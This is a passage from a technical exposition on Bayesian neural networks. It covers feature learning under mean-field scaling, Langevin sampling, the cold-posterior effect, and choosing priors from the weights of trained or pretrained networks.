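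The remedy is to strengthen the likelihood in proportion to the width N. If the noise variance is 1/N, every term in the exponent is proportional to N. The posterior mean is then 0.555 and the kernel 1.247 at every large width. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, make the same adjustment for deep networks by dividing the temperature by N. They note that without it, a mean-field network does no better than samples from its prior in the limit they study.

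The adjustment also affects the Bayesian interpretation. Someone who believes the labels have a certain amount of noise has no reason to change that belief when the network gets wider. Relative to that fixed noise level, these feature-learning posteriors are cold, and they become colder as N grows.

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) finds that a two-layer network with mean-field scaling continues to learn features as N goes to infinity, but that with a fixed noise level in the likelihood it needs more examples than under standard scaling. Feature learning in the posterior therefore does not guarantee learning from less data.

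### When data and width grow together

Many networks have far more training examples than units in a layer, so a limit with the number of examples n fixed and the width N infinite describes them poorly. If n and N grow in proportion, the penalty for changing the kernel and the benefit of fitting the labels grow at the same rate. The posterior can then change the hidden layers under standard scaling, without adjusting the likelihood.

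Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this limit exactly for networks without an activation function. They assume standard scaling and a Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each weight. The width, the input dimension and n all go to infinity with fixed ratios, and most of the results are for noiseless labels. They integrate over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each integration multiplies the kernel by a number k. For H hidden layers and n < N, this number satisfies

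1 − k/σ² = (n/N)(1 − r/k^H),

where r = YᵀK₀⁻¹Y/n compares the size of the labels with what the input kernel K₀ would predict. With σ = 1, r is about 1 if the labels look like a typical draw from the Gaussian-process prior.

In that case k = 1 and the infinite-width theory gives the right answer at any ratio n/N. If instead the labels are twice as large as expected under the prior (r = 4) and there are half as many examples as units, one hidden layer gives k = 1.69. With five layers, k is 1.225 and the kernel grows by a total factor of k⁵ = 2.76. As the number of layers increases, the total factor approaches 4. A factor of 4 maximizes the evidence, so a single exact posterior over a very deep network has nearly the same effect as MacKay's tuning of the prior width. Helias and colleagues cite a rigorous version of this result, in which infinitely deep linear networks with fixed priors have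 the same posterior as shallow ones whose priors maximize the evidence.

The prior over weights is the same throughout. It implies a distribution over kernel scales that is narrow when N is large, and enough data can move the posterior far into the tail of that distribution.

When a network has more training examples than units, its output weights alone cannot fit every label, so the hidden weights have to change. Li and Sompolinsky also proposed a heuristic version of their theory for ReLU networks, which agreed with simulations at modest depth.

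Baglioni and colleagues extend the approach to deep networks with any activation function. Their central assumption is that each layer's random kernel follows a Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of the sample covariance of N Gaussian vectors. The assumption holds only approximately for nonlinear networks, but it reduces the theory to one number per hidden layer, as in the linear case. The posterior multiplies the Gaussian-process kernel by the product of these numbers.

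They tested the theory by sampling the posteriors of networks with 200 units per layer and up to about ten layers. The tasks were distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, distinguishing cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and fitting a linear rule on random inputs. The infinite-width predictions got worse with more layers or more examples, while the new theory tracked both training and test error. On 500 random inputs, the new theory's predicted test errors were off by at most 5 to 8% with the erf activation, but with ReLU it began to fail beyond three layers.

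In these theories the effective kernel changes only in scale, which limits what the posterior can learn. With little label noise, the scale cancels out of the posterior mean and affects only the variance. Convolutional networks are less restricted, because the posterior can also reweight the correlations between different patches of an image.

Other finite-width theories allow the kernel to change in particular directions. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, the hidden units of a two-layer network align abruptly with the target function once there are enough examples or the noise is low enough. The basic theory roughly predicted when this happens but substantially underestimated the improvement in test error. The theory matched the measured learning curves once it included a self-reinforcing mechanism by which units select useful inputs.

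### How features can change without changing the prediction

The hidden kernel can differ from the kernel that governs predictions. The small model with two-component inputs is an example. If we train it on x = (1, 0) with label 1, under mean-field scaling and without noise, the mean square of the weights on the first component becomes 1.618, while that of the weights on the second stays at 1. Training has stretched the hidden representation along the training input, which is a simple kind of feature learning.

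At a second input of length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees to the first, the posterior mean is 0.5, exactly as with a fixed kernel. The variance is 0.75 × 1.618/N, because the output weights also have a mean square of 1.618 and multiply every feature equally. So the predictions behave as if the kernel had grown by the same factor in all directions. With 100 units, the standard deviation is 0.11, compared with 0.87 under standard scaling. Nearly all the difference comes from dividing by N instead of √N.

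Baglioni and colleagues found the same pattern in a ReLU network with four hidden layers and 1,000 images of cars and planes. Under mean-field scaling, the hidden activations separated into two clear blocks, one for each class. Yet a theory in which the kernel changes only in scale predicted the test error well. Mean-field networks had lower test errors than standard ones, almost entirely because of lower variance, while the posterior mean was similarly accurate under both scalings. These results do not rule out a difference in the accuracy of the means on other tasks.

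### Posteriors that choose their kernel

General theories of mean-field posteriors keep the competition between kernel cost and data fit, but allow the kernel to change shape. In Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, the width goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed. They divide the output of a standard network by √N, which is the same as mean-field scaling, and raise the likelihood to the power N. The posterior then concentrates on the outputs h and kernel K that minimize

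½ Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½ hᵀK⁻¹h + I(K).

The first term measures the fit, and the second is the penalty for producing h with the kernel K. The third, I(K), is the penalty on the kernel itself, which is zero for the Gaussian-process kernel. In the small model, I(K) is (K − 1 − log K)/2. They prove that if any label is nonzero, the best kernel differs from the Gaussian-process one.

One experiment measured how often large outputs occur in 10 million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The frequency approached the predicted rate as width increased. Another experiment sampled the posterior of a ReLU network with 128 units, trained on six points of a step function. At a test input outside the training range, the output had mean 1.936 and standard deviation 0.187, compared with 1.879 and 1.977 under standard scaling.

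The second test is weaker evidence of feature learning than it looks. Even with a fixed kernel, dividing the output by √N and strengthening the likelihood would leave the mean unchanged and reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √128, to 0.175. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the scaling, and the change of kernel accounts for at most the small shift in the mean.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks of fixed depth with mean-field scaling and an inverse temperature proportional to N. The prior probability that such a network approximates a target function to within a mean squared error ε falls like exp(−Ns), and they use s as a measure of the target's complexity. In the small model with target 1, s is 0.377 for an exact fit and 0.317 for ε = 0.01.

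Their main theorem concerns families of functions of d binary inputs. The infinite-width posterior can learn such a family from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when networks of polynomial width and weight size can compute its functions accurately. Both conditions are equivalent to s growing at most polynomially in d. Fixed-kernel methods lack this property because they need more than polynomially many examples to learn some parity functions (whether a chosen set of inputs contains an odd number of ones) that small networks can compute.

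One half of the proof builds a small network out of an infinitely wide one. It samples some of the trained units, keeps their weights in the few directions that the data have changed, and redraws the weights in the other directions from the prior. The resulting network agrees closely with the original on every input. The other half starts from a small accurate network and makes many slightly noisy copies of each unit. The copies form a wide network that computes nearly the same function and departs from the prior by only a limited amount.

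The theorem assumes a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. It concerns the number of examples, not computing time, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that any practical training algorithm finds the posterior.

If we divide the sum by N^g, the average product aw must equal N^(g−1). As N grows, this product tends to zero for g < 1, so the kernel stays fixed, and it grows without limit for g > 1. At g = 1, scaling down the output also makes the features change more. For example, dividing by 2N instead of N raises the kernel in the small model from 1.618 to 2.56. *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021) reports this effect from reducing the prior variance of the output weights, and *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) reports it from scaling down the output of deep nonlinear networks.

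### Langevin training as posterior sampling

Langevin dynamics links these posteriors to training because its long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−V/T), where V(w) is the loss plus the decay penalty. For a single weight with probability density p(w), the gradient steps carry probability downhill at a rate of −V′(w)p(w), and the added noise spreads it from crowded regions to emptier ones at a rate of −Tp′(w). The distribution stops changing when the two flows cancel, so V′p + Tp′ = 0, which exp(−V/T) solves. Helias and colleagues derive this with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under drift and noise.

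To strengthen the likelihood as the width N grows, we lower T in proportion to 1/N. We must then lower λ by the same factor to keep the prior variance T/λ fixed.

Bauer and colleagues use this correspondence to describe trained recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. Their prior variances are inversely proportional to the input dimension for the input weights, N for the hidden weights and N² for the output weights. The label noise variance is also inversely proportional to N. This amounts to mean-field scaling with a strengthened likelihood. When Bauer and colleagues trained networks with Langevin dynamics to produce a cosine wave over ten time steps, the measured kernels approached the theoretical ones as width increased.

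When the labels were weak relative to the prior scale of the weights, recurrent networks had the same hidden kernels as feedforward networks of the same depth with separate weights in each layer. These kernels already differed from the Gaussian-process kernels. Above a critical label strength, the recurrent networks' activity became correlated across time steps, but the feedforward networks' activity did not. Both kinds of network have independent Gaussian weights under the prior, so the difference comes from how the architecture shares them.

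The correspondence requires small steps, noise of equal size in all directions and a run long enough to reach the stationary distribution. The last condition is hard to check. Baglioni and colleagues sampled ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers at 2.5 training examples per unit in a layer. The training and test errors settled at the level their theory predicted, and some samplers stayed there for up to millions of updates. Then both errors dropped abruptly to new stable values, so stopping at the first plateau would have given the wrong posterior. Four different sampling algorithms agreed on the final level, and the drop became sharper in larger networks.

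### Prior scale and initialization scale

Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior can produce different features in the same network, even when the initialization matches the prior. In one example, the small model starts from normal weights with standard deviation α, uses mean-field scaling, and trains with very small steps until f = 1. Training multiplies every sum aᵢ + wᵢ by a common factor and divides every difference aᵢ − wᵢ by the same factor. For large N, the hidden kernel ends at √(α⁴ + 1). The noiseless posterior under a prior with standard deviation σ has the kernel (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4))/2.

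| α or σ | Kernel after gradient descent | Kernel under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.618 |
| 10 | 100.005 | 100.010 |

Training and the posterior agree closely when the weights grow from almost nothing or hardly move, but they differ by 14% at a scale of 1. The agreement also depends on the model. With coefficients uᵢ² − vᵢ², training from a large scale gave a different fit from the posterior.

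The prior scale and the initialization scale also have different roles. Langevin training with a prior standard deviation of 1 reaches 1.618 from any starting scale, given enough time, because the initialization affects only the path. Gradient descent without noise or decay has no prior scale, and its result depends on the initialization.

Width also affects gradient descent and the posterior differently. Under mean-field scaling, the gradient for each weight is √N times smaller than under standard scaling, and so is the effect of a weight change on the output. Baglioni and colleagues mention that the learning rate is usually raised in proportion to N to compensate. Without this increase, gradient descent would take longer but still fit the label. The posterior has no learning rate, and without a stronger likelihood its output falls toward zero however long we sample.

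Weight decay makes gradient descent sensitive to width in a similar way. With the loss ½(1 − f)², the smallest penalty that allows an output f is λN|f|, so the sum of loss and penalty is smallest at f = 1 − λN. With λ = 0.0005, a network with 1,000 units outputs 0.5, and one with 2,000 or more outputs zero. The decay coefficient therefore has to fall as 1/N, for the same reason that the temperature does.

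Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive two kernel predictors for infinitely wide networks that learn features, one from the Bayesian posterior and one from gradient descent with weight decay in the limit of small steps. Both kernels adapt to the data, and on benchmark datasets they had lower test loss than the fixed kernels of the lazy regime. The two kernels come from separate equations, so having an adaptive kernel does not make gradient training Bayesian.

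### The other meaning of "mean-field"

Mean-field variational inference, which is unrelated to mean-field scaling, approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, fitted with the standard variational objective.

Coker and colleagues prove that this approximation fails in wide networks with standard scaling if the activation is odd, meaning φ(−x) = −φ(x), as for tanh. As width grows, the best such approximation's predictions converge to the prior's, whatever the data, whereas the true posterior converges to the Gaussian-process posterior, which fits the data. In an experiment with two observations, −1 and 1, the approximate mean stayed within about 0.01 of the prior mean at widths above 1,000.

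In the small model, this happens because the approximation rules out correlations between aᵢ and wᵢ. Under standard scaling, the exact posterior fits the label through slight correlations of this kind. Without them, the approximation can produce a nonzero average output only by shifting the means of the weights, and an average output of m then requires a divergence from the prior of at least √N|m|. With noise variance 0.01, this output improves the expected log-likelihood by at most 100|m|, so the best average output is exactly zero for networks with 10,000 or more units. The posterior mode has the same penalty of √N per unit of output, because a single weight setting cannot represent correlations either.

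The theorem does not extend to every activation. Coker and colleagues give a counterexample with a non-odd activation, but show that ReLU networks can still underfit under this approximation.

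## Choosing priors from the weights of trained networks

Most work on Bayesian networks gives every weight an independent Gaussian prior, mainly for convenience. If the prior and the likelihood were both right, the Bayesian temperature of 1/n would give the best predictions on average. Lower temperatures often do better in practice, so some researchers have looked for a better prior in the weights of networks that already perform well.

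### The cold-posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They used a version of Langevin dynamics to sample the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, under a standard normal prior. At the Bayesian temperature, the averaged predictions reached 88.2% test accuracy, against 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. Cooling the posterior below a tenth of that temperature raised the accuracy, and even at a ten-thousandth of it, the averaged predictions did better than the SGD network. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between a hundredth and a fifth of the Bayesian value.

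Cooling the posterior to a tenth of the Bayesian temperature is equivalent to copying every training example ten times and dividing the variance of the Gaussian prior by ten. If one weight has a standard normal prior and a single measurement of 3 with noise variance 1, its posterior mean is 1.5, and cooling narrows the posterior without moving the mean. Copying the measurement ten times without changing the prior moves the mean to 2.73. A prior with variance 9 would give a mean of 2.7 from the single measurement, so copying the data can make up for a prior that is too narrow. In a network with batch normalization, the prior variance doesn't affect the directions of most weights, so cooling the posterior is much like copying the data alone.

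### Competing explanations

Wenzel and colleagues found little evidence that a poor sampler causes the cold posterior effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the Bayesian temperature performed best. On CIFAR-10, lower temperatures performed better at every batch size from 32 to 256, and extrapolating to an infinite number of samples did not remove their advantage. Approximation error is a more plausible cause when the method is cruder. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) describes an error that cooling could partly offset.

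The standard normal prior looked like a poor choice. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights from it, each random network favoured the same few classes for nearly all images. Deeper and wider fully connected networks also performed best at lower posterior temperatures. No prior variance they tried for the residual network removed the cold posterior effect, but this was a weak test because batch normalization cancels the scale of most of the weights.

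Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the standard likelihood is wrong because of how people assemble benchmark datasets. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if S people independently give it the same label. If the model assigns that label probability p, all S people choose it with probability p^S, so the image should count as S observations. The standard likelihood counts it once, and cooling restores some of the missing weight.

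Researchers also disagree about whether data augmentation adds evidence. Random crops and flips replace an image's log-likelihood with an average over its altered versions. Some earlier papers counted these versions by multiplying the dataset size n by 5 or 10, whereas the analysis by Wenzel and colleagues implies that n should stay the same. When they removed both augmentation and batch normalization, accuracy was 87.1% at the Bayesian temperature and 87.8% at about a fiftieth of it, with nearly equal test losses. They called this result slightly inconclusive, but the gain from lowering the temperature was much smaller than with both in use.

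*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects these explanations by proving that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits the data. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior.

In a classifier with two classes, halving the temperature squares each predicted probability, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. These sum to 0.58, so they are not a valid likelihood. Dividing them by 0.58 gives valid probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, and the factor of 0.58 has to go into the prior. The factor is 0.5 if the network is undecided about a training image and 0.82 if it is 90% sure. The implied prior therefore favours networks that make confident predictions on the training images, whatever the images' labels. It depends on the training inputs, so it is not strictly fixed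 before the data are seen. Wenzel and colleagues rejected Wilson and Izmailov's 2020 claim that changing the likelihood alone was enough.

The debate continues, but its focus has moved away from the prior. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) attributes much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, and defends the Gaussian prior as a reasonable default. In the experiments it collects, sampling an 18-layer residual network with 11.2 million weights gave 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for an ensemble of trained networks. This shows that sampled posteriors can be competitive, but not that the Bayesian temperature works better than lower ones.

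*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the question as open and cites evidence that augmentation does not account for the effect in every architecture. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures also helped Bayesian networks that learn to play simple games by reinforcement learning. It cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample, but a reinforcement learner starts with very little data. Cold optima also occur outside neural network classifiers. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) studies a solvable model of learning a distribution, in which the best temperature can be above the Bayesian value, below it or zero, depending on the problem's parameters.

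### What SGD-trained weights look like

If the Gaussian prior is at fault, the weights of trained networks might help us choose a replacement. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of network with SGD and examined the resulting weights. They used no weight decay, so that a Gaussian penalty would not influence those weights.

The first network was fully connected, with three layers and 100 units per hidden layer, and learned to classify MNIST digits. Its weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large values were more common. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the weight, described the tails reasonably well. A value more than four standard deviations from zero has probability 0.006% under a Gaussian and 0.35% under a Laplace distribution. A small convolutional network trained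 on the same digits also had heavy-tailed weights.

Fortuin and colleagues fitted a Student-t distribution to the weights of each layer in a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Its tails are heavy when it has few degrees of freedom and approach a Gaussian's as the degrees of freedom increase. The fitted distributions had few degrees of freedom in the early layers and many more in the later ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to small patches, so most of their weights are near zero and a few are large.

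Neighbouring weights in the 3 by 3 convolutional filters also tended to have similar values. In the network trained on digits, distant weights within a filter were negatively correlated in the first layer and uncorrelated in the second. The residual network had spatial correlations in every layer, and they were stronger in later ones. Fortuin and colleagues found no clear correlations between different channels of a layer, but their method could not have detected many of them, because hidden units can appear in any order and averaging over them erases most patterns that link particular units.

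### Sampling with matching priors

They then built priors from these observations and sampled the posteriors. To represent heavy tails, they used Laplace distributions and Student-t distributions with 3 degrees of freedom. For a weight of 10, a standard normal prior adds 50 to the negative log posterior, while the Student-t prior adds only about 7.

For convolutional filters they used a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between two weights is exp(−distance), with distance measured in pixels, so adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37. With unit variances, the sum of the nine weights in a 3×3 filter has variance 25 under this prior and 9 under an independent one. If the weights are summed with signs that alternate like a checkerboard, the variance under this prior is 4.2. The prior therefore favours smooth filters over rapidly alternating ones.

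Fortuin and colleagues ran the sampler five times for every combination of prior, temperature and task. Each run made 2,700 passes through the data and kept 250 samples. In fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error and higher test likelihood than the Gaussian, except for the Student-t prior on MNIST at low temperatures. With heavy-tailed priors, the cold-posterior effect disappeared or reversed, so cooling either did not improve predictions or made them worse. Results were mixed for calibration and for recognizing unfamiliar images.

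The trained weights of convolutional networks were also heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed priors gave higher test errors than Gaussian ones in almost all cases. Spatially correlated priors helped a little on the two MNIST datasets. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, they helped more at low temperatures than at the Bayesian temperature, so the cold-posterior effect grew slightly. Removing data augmentation almost eliminated the effect in this network.

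Fortuin and colleagues conclude that a wrong prior can cause the cold-posterior effect in fully connected networks, and that its cause in large image models remains unclear. The benefit of choosing a different prior also depends on the task. On nine small regression datasets, no prior did best overall and the effect did not appear, although the samplers explored those posteriors poorly. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field variational inference, the choice of prior hardly mattered.

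### A hand-run step of expectation maximization

Expectation maximization provides a formal justification for choosing a prior from trained weights. It tunes a prior to maximize the evidence, as MacKay did for the prior width. It alternates between calculating the posterior under the current prior and fitting a new prior to weights drawn from that posterior. Fortuin and colleagues describe their procedure as an approximate version run by hand, in which SGD replaces the posterior calculation and a person chooses the new family of distributions. They acknowledge a risk of overfitting because the prior depends on the data, but argue that they borrow only the general shape of the distribution.

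Substituting SGD for the posterior changes the fitted prior variance, as the line fitted to two measurements at x = 1 shows. Starting from a prior variance of 1, one exact step gives 1.24, and further steps lead to 1.75, the value that maximizes the evidence. Gradient descent without weight decay, started from weights with standard deviation α, instead ends at weights whose mean square is 1 + α²/2 on average. The fitted variance is therefore 1.5 for α = 1 and 5.5 for α = 3, so it depends partly on the initialization.

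Adding weight decay would not fix this. If we replace the posterior with its mode and repeat the procedure from a variance of 1, the fitted variance falls at every step until it reaches 0.25, a seventh of the correct value. The mode leaves out the spread of the posterior, which accounts for more than half of the mean square at the correct solution.

### What else shapes trained weights

Starting weights also persist in real networks. Some pixels at the edges of MNIST images are black in every training example. If black is encoded as 0, the weights attached to those pixels always have zero gradient, so without weight decay they keep their starting values. A histogram that pools many barely changed weights with a few large learned ones has heavy tails, whether or not a heavy-tailed prior would suit the task.

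SGD noise can produce heavy tails without any help from the data. Fortuin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Gurbuzbalaban and colleagues on this phenomenon, and a model with one weight shows how it arises. Suppose the true weight is zero, the inputs x are standard normal, and the targets are Gaussian noise ε. With one example per step and squared error, SGD makes the update

w ← (1 − ηx²)w + ηxε.

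Each step multiplies the weight by a random factor. An unusually large x makes this factor exceed 1 in absolute value, and several such steps in a row occasionally produce a very large weight. In the long run, the probability that |w| exceeds a large value t falls as t^(−a), where a solves E|1 − ηx²|^a = 1. At η = 0.38, a is about 4, so the tails fall at the same rate as those of a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. At η = 2/3, a is 2 and the variance is infinite. By contrast, the Bayesian posterior for this weight under a Gaussian prior is Gaussian for every dataset.

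This example describes one weight over time, whereas Fortuin and colleagues measured many weights at the end of training, when their learning rate had fallen from 0.05 to 0.0005. Noise may have caused the heavy tails they found, but this isn't established. Even so, the example shows that we can't infer the shape of a suitable prior from the shape of trained weights. The failure of heavy-tailed priors in convolutional networks supports the same conclusion.

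Trained weights also depend on the training data. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, which may be why the filters are smooth. A prior built from such filters uses the training images twice if we apply it to the same dataset, as in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. The Fashion-MNIST results are better evidence, because the heavy-tailed priors came from networks trained on other images. If many tasks came from one prior, the average of their posteriors would equal that prior, but a single task cannot provide this average.

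### Weights that resemble their prior

In networks with many redundant weights, exact posterior samples give little evidence about which prior would be better, though using them might avoid the problems of SGD. Kobialka and colleagues show this with the product network of N units, without dividing the output by √N, so the data fix the sum a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N at some slope β.

As under standard scaling, each weight's distribution closely resembles its prior when N is large, and what the network has learned is stored in small correlations between the paired weights aᵢ and bᵢ. Their covariance is β/N, so with 100 units and standard normal priors, a slope β of 1 gives each pair a correlation of about 0.01, and a slope of −1 gives about −0.01. Histograms of individual weights look the same for both slopes, although the functions are opposite.

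Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance prior conformity. They also prove an exact result about the lengths of whole layers in deep ReLU networks without biases. Let W_l be the weights of layer l, d_l their number and σ_l² their prior variance. Under the posterior, the quantity

E‖W_l‖²/σ_l² − d_l

is the same for every layer. The prior alone would make it zero, so it measures how far the data have changed a layer's average squared length.

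The proof combines two facts. Multiplying any one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, so the product W_l · ∇L is the same for every layer. Integrating by parts over the posterior then gives

E[W_l · ∇(nL)] + E‖W_l‖²/σ_l² = d_l.

Subtracting the equations for two layers cancels the loss term. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in its first layer and 100 in its second, all with prior variance 1. If the data raise the average squared length of the first layer from 1,000 to 1,005, that of the second must rise from 100 to 105. This increase of 5 is 0.5% for the first layer and 5% for the second, so it affects individual weights less in larger layers.

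Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 independent chains, for networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. The theorem does not cover these networks exactly, since they include biases. Weights in the middle layers closely followed their Gaussian priors. Those in the input and output layers did not, and some of their distributions had several peaks. The weights were still correlated in intricate ways, which shows that the data had shaped the posterior.

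Prior conformity makes expectation maximization very slow. Suppose the product network has 100 units, standard scaling and a prior variance of 1, and we observe an output of 2. The evidence is largest at a prior variance of about 2, but the posterior mean square of the hidden weights is only 1.03. Someone who fitted a new prior to posterior samples of these weights would conclude that the old one was nearly right. The same would happen with most other starting variances, so agreement between prior and posterior histograms is not evidence for the prior.

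### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Weights from earlier tasks are a sounder source for a prior, because we can fix it before seeing the new data. Suppose the same weights generated datasets D₁ and D₂. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | w) p(w | D₁),

so the posterior from the old task is exactly the right prior for the new one.

In the line example, suppose an earlier measurement at x = −1 gave the value 2, with noise variance 1, before the usual two measurements at x = 1. The earlier measurement constrains w₀ − w₁, which the measurements at x = 1 do not. Including it changes the predicted height at x = 3 from 3.2 to 1.87 and reduces the standard deviation from 1.90 to 1.51. A histogram of a trained network's weights could not provide this information because it does not record which weight has which value.

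Keeping only the trained weights from the old task loses part of the benefit. Gradient descent from zero on the earlier measurement ends at (1, −1). A Gaussian prior with variance 1 centred there predicts 1.2 at x = 3, but the standard deviation is 1.90, the same as without the earlier task. A single set of weights gives the prior's centre but not its variance in each direction. Tarshish and colleagues made a related objection to treating tuned starting weights as a prior.

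Centring a prior on one pretrained network is useful because it preserves the arrangement of the hidden units, so the prior can encode what each unit does. Averaging the weights of two equivalent networks whose units are in different orders may give a network that computes a different function. Priors fitted to many separately trained networks therefore tend to keep only properties that survive reordering, such as heavy tails or smooth filters. For example, *The Deep Weight Prior* (Atanov and colleagues, 2018), cited by Fortuin and colleagues, learns a distribution over convolutional filters from networks trained on one dataset and uses it as the prior for another.

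Sommer and Rügamer note that treating a pretrained model as a prior makes transferring knowledge between tasks a Bayesian problem. They also report an experiment that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. Holding the other weights fixed amounts to giving them a prior of zero width at their pretrained values. Compared with SGD, sampling improved a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95 but increased the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

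Pretrained weights also depend on their initialization, optimizer and training length. This is compatible with Bayes' rule, since a prior may come from any source independent of the new data. How well such a prior works depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. If the true line in the example had changed between the two tasks, the old measurement would make the prediction at x = 3 more confident without making it more accurate, and we could not detect the mistake from the new measurements at x = 1.
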